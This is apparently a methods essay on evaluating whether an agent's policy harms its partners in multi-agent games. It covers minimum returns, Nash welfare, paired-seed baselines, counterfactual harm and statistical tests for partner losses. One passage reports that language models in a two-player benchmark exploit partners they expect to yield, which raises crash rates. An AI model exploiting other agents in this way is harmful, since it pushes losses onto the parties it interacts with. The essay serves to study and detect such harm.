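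These losses fell on the permanent cleaners described earlier. The researcher model added an explicit way to share the cleaning in all four runs where the goal was the minimum and in none of the four where the goal was output, although its own instructions differed only in the name of the goal.

In three of the four runs, the solution was a rota. An agent cleans when

(agent number + number of completed shifts) mod 10 < number of cleaners

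with shifts of about 50 steps and two or three cleaners at a time. With three cleaners, each agent cleans for three shifts in every ten, or 300 of an episode's 1,000 steps. In the fourth run, all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating according to how dirty the river was. The researcher model also warned the program writer about permanent cleaners, using the example of a team in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each.

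With Gemini, fairness reduced the team's total by only about 40 points, or 1%, and raised the lowest return by about 500. With Sonnet, the total fell by 550 points, or 18%, and the lowest return rose by 375. Gallego attributes the difference to Sonnet having more trouble writing programs that coordinate the rota and divide up the orchard. If so, much of the 18% drop comes from poor coordination, which a better programmer could avoid. Each condition had only two runs, so neither percentage is precise.

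A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, produced more when it optimised the lowest return than when it optimised output directly. Its team mean was 171 instead of 87, and its lowest return was 137 instead of −371. These are single runs, so they show only that the two goals don't have to conflict. In Gathering, a four-agent game in which nobody has to do unrewarded work, optimising output alone produced equality of 0.96 or higher and a lowest return of about 580. Output and fairness conflict most when the group depends on a job that earns little reward, and in Clean Up taking turns removed most of that conflict.

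Because a single program controlled all ten agents, none could refuse its shift. The experiment shows that work can be divided both productively and fairly, but agents with different owners would also need a reason to stick to that division.

One failed run shows levelling down in practice. Gallego compared the system with GEPA, a method that improves only the instructions given to the program writer. In one of the two runs with Sonnet and the minimum as the goal, every agent cleaned and nobody ate. The team mean was −287, and the reported averages imply that the worst-off agent lost about 300 points. The run was therefore a disaster as measured by the minimum, but its equality score was 1.00, the highest possible. Under Gemma's starting program, each agent lost 1,000 points and equality was again 1.

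The index is unreliable in other ways when returns are negative. For returns of −10, −10, −10 and −30, the total is negative, so the gaps between agents add to the score and equality is 1.25. When gains and losses nearly cancel, dividing by a small total exaggerates the gaps, as in Gemma's output-optimised run, which had an equality score of −1.11. The index should be used only when every return is at least zero, and even then it should be reported with the mean.

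### Returns on different scales

To find the worst-off agent, an evaluator has to assume that a point represents the same benefit to every agent. Mohamed and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. Two of the five Clean Up agents received 2 points per apple and the other three received 1. All five ate about the same number of apples, so the two ended with about twice the return of the others. An evaluator using the minimum return would therefore count the three as worse off, although they ate about as many apples as the other two.

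An advantage of Nash welfare over the minimum is that doubling all of one agent's rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the product of the returns doubles for every policy. With the minimum, doubling an agent's rewards can change which agent counts as the worst-off. However, Nash welfare is sensitive to the choice of zero, since adding 100 to every return makes a loss of 5 proportionally tiny.

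GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues' set of high-stakes two-player scenarios, deals with this by measuring each player's gain from the worst payoff it could get in the game:

Nash welfare = (payoff of player 1 − its lowest payoff) × (payoff of player 2 − its lowest payoff)

In the earlier Chicken example, the players get 3 each if both back down, or 5 and 1 if only one does. The sum is 6 either way, but the minimum and Nash welfare are both higher when both back down. The minimum is 3 rather than 1 and, if a crash gives both players 0, Nash welfare is 3 × 3 = 9 rather than 5 × 1 = 5.

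Exact ties of this kind occur in 33% of the benchmark's Chicken scenarios. In another 6%, the sum is strictly higher when only one player backs down. A language model made up the payoffs, so Cobben and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the particular numbers by repeatedly replacing them with others in the same order of preference. In Chicken, the outcome with the highest sum changed in 67% of the draws. The outcome with the highest minimum can't change in this test, because the worse-off player always gets its second-best payoff when both players back down and its third-best when only one does. That is a good reason to prefer the minimum when the numbers are rough guesses.

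Nash welfare falls between the two, and a payoff that nobody receives can change which outcome it ranks higher. Suppose the player that holds firm gets 6 instead of 5. If a crash gives 0, Nash welfare is 9 for the equal outcome and 6 for the unequal one. If a crash gives −10, each player's gain over a crash is 10 larger, so the values are 13 × 13 = 169 and 16 × 11 = 176. The unequal outcome now ranks higher, although the payoffs in both outcomes are unchanged.

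If the same two players met repeatedly and took turns holding firm, each would average 3 in the original example, the same as if both had always backed down. The benchmark's scenarios are played only once, so the player left with 1 has no later turn to hold firm. Some models take advantage of a partner they expect to yield. When models read in added instructions that the other side would swerve, they often went straight. Because both players reasoned this way, crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the instructions described a binding contract, and to 26% when they described an exchange of messages.

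The minimum return can miss exploitation when one role always yields low returns, even if all returns are on the same scale. Suppose that one role in a team of four normally yields 20 and the others each yield 100, and that a tested policy then takes 40 points from an agent in one of the higher-return roles. The minimum is still 20. Equality falls from 0.81 to 0.75, but it would also change if the low-return role began to yield more or less. Rotating the agents through the roles, where possible, would even out their long-run returns. If each agent has skills for only one role, its return is better compared with what it normally gets in that role than with its partners' returns.

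## Comparing each partner with its own baseline

An evaluator can find out what a policy costs a particular partner by running the same game twice and changing only that policy:

1. Fix the seed, the agents' seats and the partners' policies.
2. Run the game with a reference policy in the seat under test, and record every agent's return.
3. Run it again with the tested policy in that seat.
4. For each agent, subtract the return in the reference run from the return in the tested run.
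5. Repeat with many seeds and average each agent's differences.
6. Report the average for every partner and point out the lowest.

For agent i, the result is

Dᵢ = average over seeds of (Rᵢ with the tested policy − Rᵢ with the reference policy)

The tested policy harms partner i relative to this baseline if the expected value of Dᵢ is negative. As with the minimum return, the evaluation must average Dᵢ for each partner before finding the lowest value. Otherwise, partners that merely take turns losing would look harmed.

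This procedure can reveal losses that the minimum return misses. Suppose the averages over many seeds are:

| Agent | Reference policy in seat A | Tested policy in seat A | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| B | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| C | 16 | 9 | −7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Team mean | 10.5 | 11.25 | +0.75 |
| Minimum | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The mean and the minimum both rise, yet C loses 7. The minimum doesn't reflect this loss because C started as the best-off agent and still has more than D afterward. Leximin also ranks the tested policy higher, and Nash welfare rises from 9.9 to 10.6. The equality index falls, but only from 0.82 to 0.81.

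Looking at the partners alone helps only a little. Their average return falls from 10.7 to 9, which shows that at least one partner lost but not which one. The other secondary measure that Agapiou and colleagues suggest, inequality within the background population, is misleading here. Equality among B, C and D rises from 0.79 to 0.90 because C's loss brings its return closer to the other two. Both measures imply a comparison with a game without the focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues don't specify what should replace those agents, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

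### Choosing the baseline

Suppose A and B can deliver a load together by either of two routes. Route 1 suits A and route 2 suits B. If they choose different routes, each delivers what it can alone. The payoffs are:

| | B takes route 1 | B takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes route 1 | A gets 9, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |
| A takes route 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 8 |

B follows A's lead. The tested policy plays A and always takes route 1, so B gets 5. If the reference policy always takes route 2, B would have got 8, and the tested policy harms it by 3. If the baseline is B working alone, B would have got 4, and the tested policy benefits it by 1. The team mean can't settle the matter, since it is 7 on either route. Other baselines give other answers:

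| Baseline | B's return under the baseline | B's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy that takes route 2 | 8 | −3 |
| A and B take turns with the routes | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Least favourable Pareto-optimal equilibrium | 5 | 0 |
| B works alone | 4 | +1 |
| A is inactive and B waits for it | 0 | +5 |

For a developer choosing between two policies, such as an agent's current version and its proposed replacement, the natural baseline is a reference policy in the same seat. A negative difference means that the partner would be better off with the reference policy. The tested policy may still be acceptable by a wider standard, because ordinary behaviour looks harmful next to an unusually generous reference.

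An inactive agent gives a baseline for everything the tested policy does. Here B's gain of 5 is misleadingly large, because most of it comes from B's low baseline, in which B waits for an agent that never moves. Removing the agent avoids this but can change the rules of the game. In the version of Escape Room described earlier, a group of five needs three agents at the lever, but a group of four needs only two. Comparing with the agent's absence also sets a demanding standard when resources are limited. Any agent that eats apples may leave fewer for the others, so even one that takes a modest share can count as harmful.

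When the baseline is the partner acting alone, the partner can take its best independent course instead of waiting for help. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, use this standard for two agents that travel to separate destinations and can save time by meeting at certain points. They prove that in any stable cooperative plan, each agent arrives at least as early as it would by its fastest independent route. But different stable plans can favour different agents, so a partner can gain from cooperation and still get much the smaller share. A victim of extortion is in a similar position, earning more than under mutual defection but less than under mutual cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent leaves a meeting point at time 8 instead of 7 because it waited for the other, but its whole journey takes 18 instead of 19.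 The comparison therefore has to cover the whole episode, since a loss at one step may lead to a larger gain later.

Mutual cooperation is a higher standard, so it exposes losses that a partner suffers because both sides behave badly, as in mutual defection. But many games have several cooperative outcomes. A and B can cooperate on either route 1 or route 2, so an evaluator has to pick one or assume that they take turns.

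Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, choose a baseline for an AI assistant that has to work with people whose preferences it doesn't know. They assume that people in the target population usually manage to cooperate with one another, in the sense that a pair's payoffs come close to some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Çelikok and colleagues call an equilibrium Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is strictly better for both players. Since the pair might reach any of these equilibria, they use the one with the lowest payoff for the partner:

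altruistic regret = sum over rounds of (partner's payoff in that equilibrium − partner's actual payoff)

The tested policy's altruistic regret for B is 0. The players are in equilibrium if both take route 1 or both take route 2, and the lower of B's two payoffs is 5. A third equilibrium, in which both choose at random, gives A about 5.4 and B 4.8, but it doesn't count because both do better on route 2. An assistant can therefore always insist on its own preferred equilibrium and still have zero altruistic regret, provided the partner goes along with it.

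The standard is weaker still in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection counts as Pareto-optimal because it is the only equilibrium of a single round. A policy that defects against a defector therefore has no altruistic regret. If it defects against a cooperator, its regret is 1 per round, even though the cooperator gets 3 less than it would under mutual cooperation. To compute altruistic regret, the evaluator must also know the game's equilibria, which is feasible for a small payoff table but not for a game like Clean Up.

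### What an agent adds to the team

A difference reward, a training signal for cooperative agents, uses the same kind of comparison as the paired procedure but applies it to the team's return:

difference reward of agent i = team return − team return if agent i had taken a default action

In the four-agent example, A's difference reward is 45 − 42 = +3 when the reference policy is the default. A gains 8, C loses 7, and the other two partners gain 1 each, so A's partners lose 5 overall. The difference reward therefore shows that A adds to the team's total but hides C's loss.

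Training on difference rewards wouldn't protect C either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that when agents share a reward, switching to difference rewards doesn't change the pure-strategy equilibria. A difference reward subtracts a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it changes how noisy the learning signal is but not which action is best. So if the shared reward is the sum of all returns, C is no safer with difference rewards than with training on that sum.

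Leaving out the agent's own gain comes closer to measuring harm, but adding up the effects on its partners can still hide a large loss to one of them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each bidder for the total loss that its presence causes the others. In Garrido-Merchán's example, one bidder values item X at 6, a second values item Y at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives X to the first bidder and Y to the second. Without the first bidder, the third would have received both items. Before payments, the third bidder loses 9 and the second gains 5 because the first is present, so the first pays the net loss of 9 − 5 = 4. The auction's calculation also reallocates the items when a bidder is removed, whereas the paired procedure keeps the partners' policies fixed.

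### Maximising the smallest gain

Bargaining theory offers a way to choose between policies once an evaluator has a baseline for each agent. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they fail to agree. The egalitarian rule then picks the outcome with the largest value of

the smallest of (R₁ − d₁), (R₂ − d₂), …, (Rₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is agent i's return at the disagreement point. If the paired baseline supplies these values, the rule picks the policy with the highest lowest difference.

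The egalitarian rule can give a different result from maximin. Suppose a second candidate policy raises all four returns in the earlier example by 0.5, to 10.5, 10.5, 16.5 and 6.5. Its mean is 11 and its minimum is 6.5. The tested policy is higher on both measures, with a mean of 11.25 and a minimum of 7. The egalitarian rule picks the second candidate because its smallest gain is +0.5, while the tested policy's is −7.

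In the two-route example, with working alone as the disagreement point, A and B would take route 1 one time in three under the egalitarian rule, and each would average 7, a gain of 3. Equal gains in points may not be a fair target if a point is worth more to one agent than to the other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead equalises each agent's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained. A can gain at most 5 and B at most 4, so they would take route 1 four times in nine, and each would get two-thirds of its maximum gain.

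Both rules protect whatever advantages the baseline contains. Under either rule, losing a point counts the same for an agent that starts with 16 as for one that starts with 6, so it makes sense to report the minimum return alongside the lowest paired difference.

### Losses that an average conceals

The paired procedure relies on the counterfactual comparative account of harm from philosophy, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm* and show that an average can conceal harm even when all recipients are of one kind.

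Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of those killed by treatment 2 (10% of all patients) would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

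Averaging paired differences over seeds can likewise cancel a partner's gains against its losses. If a partner gains 4 on half the seeds and loses 4 on the other half, Dᵢ is 0. An evaluator can find the losses by also reporting

average loss = average over seeds of the larger of 0 and (return with the reference policy − return with the tested policy)

which is 2 in this case. A doctor can never observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so Richens and colleagues need a causal model to estimate what would have happened. In a simulated game, the evaluator can rerun the episode and see.

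Measuring how much a partner's returns vary cannot replace comparing them with a baseline. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with a volatile return. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the strength of the penalty, and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only losses relative to leaving the investment alone never reduces the expected return.

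### Failing to help and causing a loss

A negative paired difference may mean only that the tested policy was less generous than the reference. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of Batman, who considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him. If Robin were a caddy who received new clubs every season, the same decision could well count as harm.

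Their definition therefore adds a default utility, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for that person than the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. They give no general method for setting the default. Under this definition, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips. In a game, the default might be what a partner normally earns in its role. If a partner normally earns 10, a tested policy that is less generous than the reference and leaves it with 12 instead of 15 would then not harm it.

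A simple counterfactual comparison also fails when a second cause would have produced the same loss. In the standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so by this comparison it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues get the intuitive answer, that the heart attack caused his death, by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. With that fact fixed, he would have lived if he hadn't had the heart attack.

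The same thing can happen in a game. Suppose A's policy takes five apples from C, and B would otherwise have taken them one step later. When the reference policy plays A, B takes the apples, so C's paired difference is 0. The evaluator can reveal A's role with a third run, in which the reference policy plays A and the game prevents B from taking those apples. C then keeps all five.

The right comparison depends on the decision. For a developer choosing between the two policies, the difference of 0 is correct, because switching to the reference policy wouldn't help C. But it shouldn't be used to decide who caused C's loss. When A and B both run the tested policy, replacing either one leaves C's return unchanged because the other takes the apples, but replacing both raises C's return by five. An evaluator should therefore replace all copies of the tested policy together as well as one at a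 time.

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that Richens and colleagues can handle such cases with a more general formula, which follows an action's effects along selected causal paths. But they object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to select the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple causal models. The paired difference is therefore the more practical starting point for large simulated games, with extra runs where it appears from the logs that a second agent would have caused the same loss.

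### Learning partners, diverging runs and unfair baselines

The procedure assumes that partners follow the same policies in both runs. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies are frozen. Suppose B has to learn which route to take. Against the tested policy, it first tries route 2 and gets 4, then learns to give in and take route 1 for 5. Against the reference policy, it gets 8 throughout. Its paired difference shrinks from −4 to −3, but only because B has learned to give in. An evaluator can still make a fair comparison by running B's whole learning process once against each policy, starting from the same state. Each pair of learning histories then counts as one comparison, however many episodes it contains, and the results should show how the difference changes over time. Language-model partners that keep a memory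 between episodes need the same treatment.

A shared seed guarantees identical conditions only until the two policies first act differently. If A leaves an apple uneaten in one run, the simulator may draw one fewer random number, which can change every random event that follows. Giving each location and time step its own random numbers prevents this, although the agents will still end up in different places. The average difference remains a sound estimate after the runs diverge, but pairing then does less to reduce the number of runs needed. The average loss becomes less reliable because bad luck on some seeds looks like harm. Running the reference policy twice with different random events shows how large the average loss can be from chance alone.

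The baseline may be exploitative. C's return of 16 in the four-agent example might have depended on taking 7 points from A in every game. If the tested policy only stops this, the comparison counts the end of an unfair advantage as a loss of 7 for C. The comparison can also miss exploitation. If the reference policy already exploits a partner and the tested policy does so equally, every difference is 0. Beckers and colleagues raise the same objection to using a default action as the baseline, because a doctor who follows standard guidelines then causes no harm by definition, even if the patient has a terrible reaction to the drug.

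Developers who compare each version of an agent only with the previous one are especially likely to miss this problem. If each version takes another half point from a partner, the loss may be too small for any single comparison to detect, but after ten versions it adds up to five points. Comparing every version with the same early one would reveal the accumulated loss. It wouldn't reveal exploitation already present in that early version, which is a reason to set a minimum acceptable return for each partner before testing begins.

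## How many runs it takes to show that one partner is harmed

A partner's average paired difference depends partly on which seeds the evaluator happened to use. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary from one set of n seeds to another:

standard error = √((σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n)

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the partner's return with the tested and the reference policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two returns across seeds. If the same seeds tend to be lucky for the partner under both policies, much of the luck cancels in the subtraction. If the two policies are run on separate seeds, ρ is 0 and none of the luck cancels.

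Suppose a partner's returns have a standard deviation of 6 under both policies and a correlation of 0.8, and the partner loses 2 on average over 30 seeds. The standard error is √(14.4/30) = 0.69 with pairing and √(72/30) = 1.55 without, so the loss is 2.9 standard errors from zero with pairing but only 1.3 without. If the policy did no harm, an apparent loss at least that many standard errors from zero would occur about 0.4% of the time with pairing and about 10% without. An evaluator without pairing would need 150 seeds for each policy to match the precision of 30 pairs.

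Correlations this high do occur. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained the government in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, on the same 22 seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when Sharma treated the runs as independent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends paired comparisons for learned agents, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends them for language models.

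### When pairing fails

Pairing helps only if a shared seed gives both runs similar luck, and their luck can diverge before the first move. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two agents whose neural networks differ in size. If the whole program uses one random number generator, setting up the larger network uses more random numbers. The environment then starts the two agents in different places, even though both runs have seed 0. Using separate seeds for the agents and the environment prevents this.

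Random events can also become mismatched later, as in the earlier example of the uneaten apple, unless each event has its own random number. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) illustrate the problem with a simulated vaccine that has no effect but still uses a random number. An evaluator can run a similar check by making the reference policy draw one random number and ignore it. If the partners' returns change, the events are no longer matched. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found that matching the events in disease models reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold in some applications.

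Even with matched events, the agents may behave so differently from the start that the correlation vanishes. The standard error in the example is then 1.55, the same as with separate seeds. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than using separate seeds. This could happen if starting near the apples helps a partner under the reference policy but makes it a target under the tested one. With a correlation of −0.3, the standard error would be 1.77. With language-model agents, the correlation can also be low because the seed may fix the game but not the models' replies. The correlation can differ between partners in the same game, so the evaluator should report it for each partner.

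### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Evaluators often don't know in advance which partner might be harmed, so they estimate the difference for every partner and look at the lowest. That estimate is biased downward, like the lowest return in a single episode, because a partner can come last through bad luck alone. If the tested policy has the same true effect on every partner, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of four estimates is on average about 1.03 standard errors below the true effect, and the lowest of ten about 1.54. At a standard error of 0.69, a harmless policy would appear to lower the return of the worst-affected of ten partners by about 1.1 points.

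The errors are rarely independent within one game. If four agents compete for a fixed total, one agent's good luck lowers what is left for the others, and the lowest estimate is on average about 1.19 standard errors too low. If the agents tend to have good and bad luck together, the bias is smaller.

Testing each partner separately has the same problem. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With four tests, it is about 19%.

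Market researchers call the reverse of this problem the winner's curse, in which the version that performs best in an experiment usually does worse afterwards. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared ways of correcting for it and found that no method was best throughout. When the true differences were large, the uncorrected estimate did best. So a correction matters little if one partner's loss is many standard errors larger than anyone else's. It matters most when all the partners fare about equally, which is also when a researcher is most likely to conclude wrongly that one of them is harmed.

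Measures of the gap between agents are biased too. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied differences in a model's accuracy between groups of people. They show that common measures, such as the gap between the best and worst group, overstate the true differences and can show a gap where none exists. For the variance between groups, they derive the size of the error:

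expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error

If four partners' estimated differences have a variance of 0.50 and each has a standard error of 0.69, sampling noise accounts for about 0.48 of that 0.50, which is the standard error squared. This calculation assumes the estimates are independent, but even as a rough check it gives an evaluator reason not to read much into such a spread.

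### Ranking agents within each run

Ranking the agents separately in each run creates a similar gap, and adding runs doesn't remove it. In their Clean Up study, Mohamed and colleagues ranked the five agents in each trained group by final return. They then averaged the returns of the top-ranked agents across the eight groups, then those of the second-ranked agents, and so on. Unlike averaging by agent number, this keeps fixed roles visible.

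Suppose all five agents have the same expected return of 270, and chance alone gives their measured returns a standard deviation of 30. If we rank the agents within each group by measured return and average each rank across groups, the five averages would be about 305, 285, 270, 255 and 235. Using 800 groups instead of eight would make these averages more precise but leave them just as far apart. Playing more episodes with each group would narrow the gap, because it reduces the noise in each agent's return.

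A better method is to rank the agents on one set of episodes and report their returns on another. If the roles are fixed, the agent that came last in the first set will also do badly in the second. If the ranking reflected only luck, all five agents will average about 270 in the second set.

Chance cannot explain the most unequal Clean Up result. Cleaning carried no penalty, so the poorest agents' average of 0 means that one agent in every group got practically nothing. Ranking the agents is a more serious concern when the reported gap is only a few times the noise.

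### Testing several partners

One way to avoid the bias is to use half the seeds to choose the suspected victim and the other half to test only that partner. The test seeds don't affect the choice, so their estimate is unbiased and a single test at 5% is enough. With only 15 seeds left for the test, however, the estimate is less precise. The standard error in the example rises from 0.69 to 0.98, so the loss of 2 is only 2.0 standard errors from zero. The partner chosen from the first half may also be the wrong one.

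Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Berman and colleagues found that it worked best when the options were similar. But if the halves pick different partners, the average no longer measures any one partner's loss.

Holm's correction uses all the seeds for every partner. For each partner, the evaluator computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a loss at least as large as the observed one if the policy did no harm. With m partners, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Suppose the p-values for C, D and B are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.40. C counts as harmed because 0.004 is below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. D does not, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2, or 0.025, although D would have counted as harmed in a separate test.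 The method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

The loss of 2 in the paired example has a p-value of about 0.004, so it would be significant even as the smallest of ten p-values, where the threshold is 0.005. Without pairing, the p-value is 0.10, which would not be significant even if the evaluator tested only one partner. The correction works only if it includes every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies it to all pairs of models by default, including pairs that a user might leave out of the results.

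Simultaneous bootstrap intervals show the size of each loss as well as whether it is significant:

1. Draw 30 seeds at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keep all the partners' results for each seed together.
2. Recompute every partner's average difference, and measure how many standard errors it has moved from its original value.
3. Record the largest of these moves.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and find the value c that 95% of the largest moves do not exceed.
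5. Give each partner an interval of its original average plus or minus c standard errors.

In about 95% of experiments, every interval will contain its true value. For four independent partners and many seeds, c is about 2.5, compared with 1.96 for a single partner. c is smaller if the partners' results rise and fall together, because the resampling preserves that pattern. Bootstrapping the gap between the best and worst partner directly would work less well, because Lum and colleagues show that resampling adds a second layer of noise, which exaggerates such gaps further.

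An evaluator who has already picked out the worst partner can also use a confidence interval that accounts for this selection. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares four intervals for an analyst who tests only the smallest p-value, and all four keep 95% coverage.

### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

Two partners can have the same average loss for very different reasons. In this example, the 5% quantile is the value that a partner's difference reaches or falls below in the worst 5% of runs:

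| Paired differences | Mean | Share of negative runs | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 in every run | −2 | 100% | −2 |
| −20 in 10% of runs, 0 in the rest | −2 | 10% | −20 |
| −27 in 10% of runs, +3 in the rest | 0 | 10% | −27 |
| −1 in 80% of runs, +4 in the rest | 0 | 80% | −1 |

The mean shows the partner's overall loss but not how it is spread over the runs. The share of negative runs shows how consistent the loss is but not how large. Only the low quantile shows the rare losses of 20 and 27, but it doesn't describe an ordinary run.

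Both the share and the quantile need a baseline, because chance makes about half the differences negative even when the partner is unharmed. In the earlier example with 30 seeds, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3.8. If they are normally distributed, a true average loss of 2 makes about 70% of them negative, and the 5% quantile is −8.2. For an unharmed partner, the figures would be 50% and −6.2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test for this purpose, which compares two samples from the same model.

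A rare loss may not appear in a small number of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a learning algorithm, DQN, that fails badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs contain no failure about 60% of the time, and the algorithm then looks better and more reliable than it is. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

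Some robust averages remove rare losses. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For the partner that loses 27 in a tenth of its runs, it would show a gain of 3. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says that the organisers played 80 episodes in the final evaluation, compared with four during development, and used the interquartile mean over episodes to check the ranking of the teams. That is a reasonable way to check whether a few unusual episodes decided the ranking, but it would be a poor way to look for harm.

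### Training runs and episodes

The relevant sample size depends on the claim. An evaluator can treat each seeded game as a separate observation to show that one finished policy harms a partner. But to show that a learning method tends to produce harmful policies, the evaluator has to train several policies and count each training run once, no matter how many episodes follow it.

If there are G training runs with E episodes each, the standard error of a partner's average difference is

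√(b²/G + w²/(G × E))

where b is the standard deviation between training runs and w the standard deviation between episodes of one run. Suppose b is 5, w is 10, and the evaluator plays 100 episodes after each of eight training runs. The correct standard error is 1.80. Treating all 800 episodes as independent gives 0.40, so a loss of 2 would seem to be five standard errors from zero when it is really 1.1. Playing 1,000 episodes per run lowers the correct figure only to 1.77. In the same way, Gallego's two runs per condition count as two, no matter how many seeds tested each program.

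Evaluations of language models have the same structure when a model plays one scenario several times or answers several questions about one passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error that allows for the similarity of results within such a cluster. *evalci* instead resamples whole clusters in the bootstrap. Mistakes of this general kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

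### A rule for accepting a policy

A result of "no significant harm" may mean only that the evaluator ran too few games. Sharma gives an approximation for the power of a test, the probability that it detects a real effect. For a one-sided test at 5%, it becomes

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − true loss / standard error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true loss of 2 in the 30-seed example, power is 89% with pairing but only 36% without. An evaluator without pairing would therefore miss the loss about two times in three. If "no significant harm" were enough for approval, a developer could improve a harmful policy's chances by testing it less.

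A non-inferiority rule puts the burden of proof on the policy. Before testing, the evaluator fixes a margin, the largest average loss that would be acceptable for a partner. The tested policy passes only if the lower confidence limit for every partner's difference stays above minus that margin. Here are three possible results for a partner with a margin of 1.5 and one-sided 95% limits:

| Seeds | Average difference | Lower limit | Upper limit | Significant loss? | Within the margin? |
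|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.5 | No | Yes |
| 30 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +0.4 | No | No |
| 120 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row the loss is not significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.0, so the policy fails. In the last row the partner almost certainly loses something, but less than the margin. The evaluator has to judge whether 1.5 points is acceptable for the game and the partner before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can choose a margin that lets the policy pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise fixes its bounds beforehand, though it tests for changes in either direction.

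The rule needs no Holm correction. If the policy harms one partner by more than the margin, that partner's limit will wrongly clear the margin at most 5% of the time, however many other partners the evaluator tests. Adding partners makes a harmless policy less likely to pass. If each of ten independent partners has a 90% chance of clearing the margin, all ten will clear it only 35% of the time.

For one partner, the approximate number of seeds needed is

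n = 8.56 × variance of the difference / L²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting a true loss of L with a one-sided 5% test. It also gives a policy with no effect a 90% chance of passing with a margin of L. For the example's standard deviations and correlation, the numbers are:

| L | Paired seeds | Seeds per policy without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 155 |
| 1 | 124 | 617 |
| 0.5 | 494 | 2,467 |

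Halving L quadruples the number of runs needed. With ten independent partners and a margin of 1, a harmless policy would need about 225 paired seeds for a 90% chance that all ten pass.

Because the rule uses the average difference, it can still accept a policy that occasionally does great damage. With enough runs, the partner that gains 3 in most games and loses 27 in a tenth of them would pass with any positive margin. An evaluator can also limit how often large losses occur, for example by requiring that a partner lose more than 10 points in fewer than 5% of runs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent runs, and 59 are enough only if none of them contains such a loss.

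## What distinguishes exploitation from other causes of loss

A partner's return can fall for many reasons besides exploitation:

- Chance: the partner was unlucky on the seeds that the evaluator used.
- Incompetence: the tested policy plays badly, and its mistakes hurt everyone, itself included.
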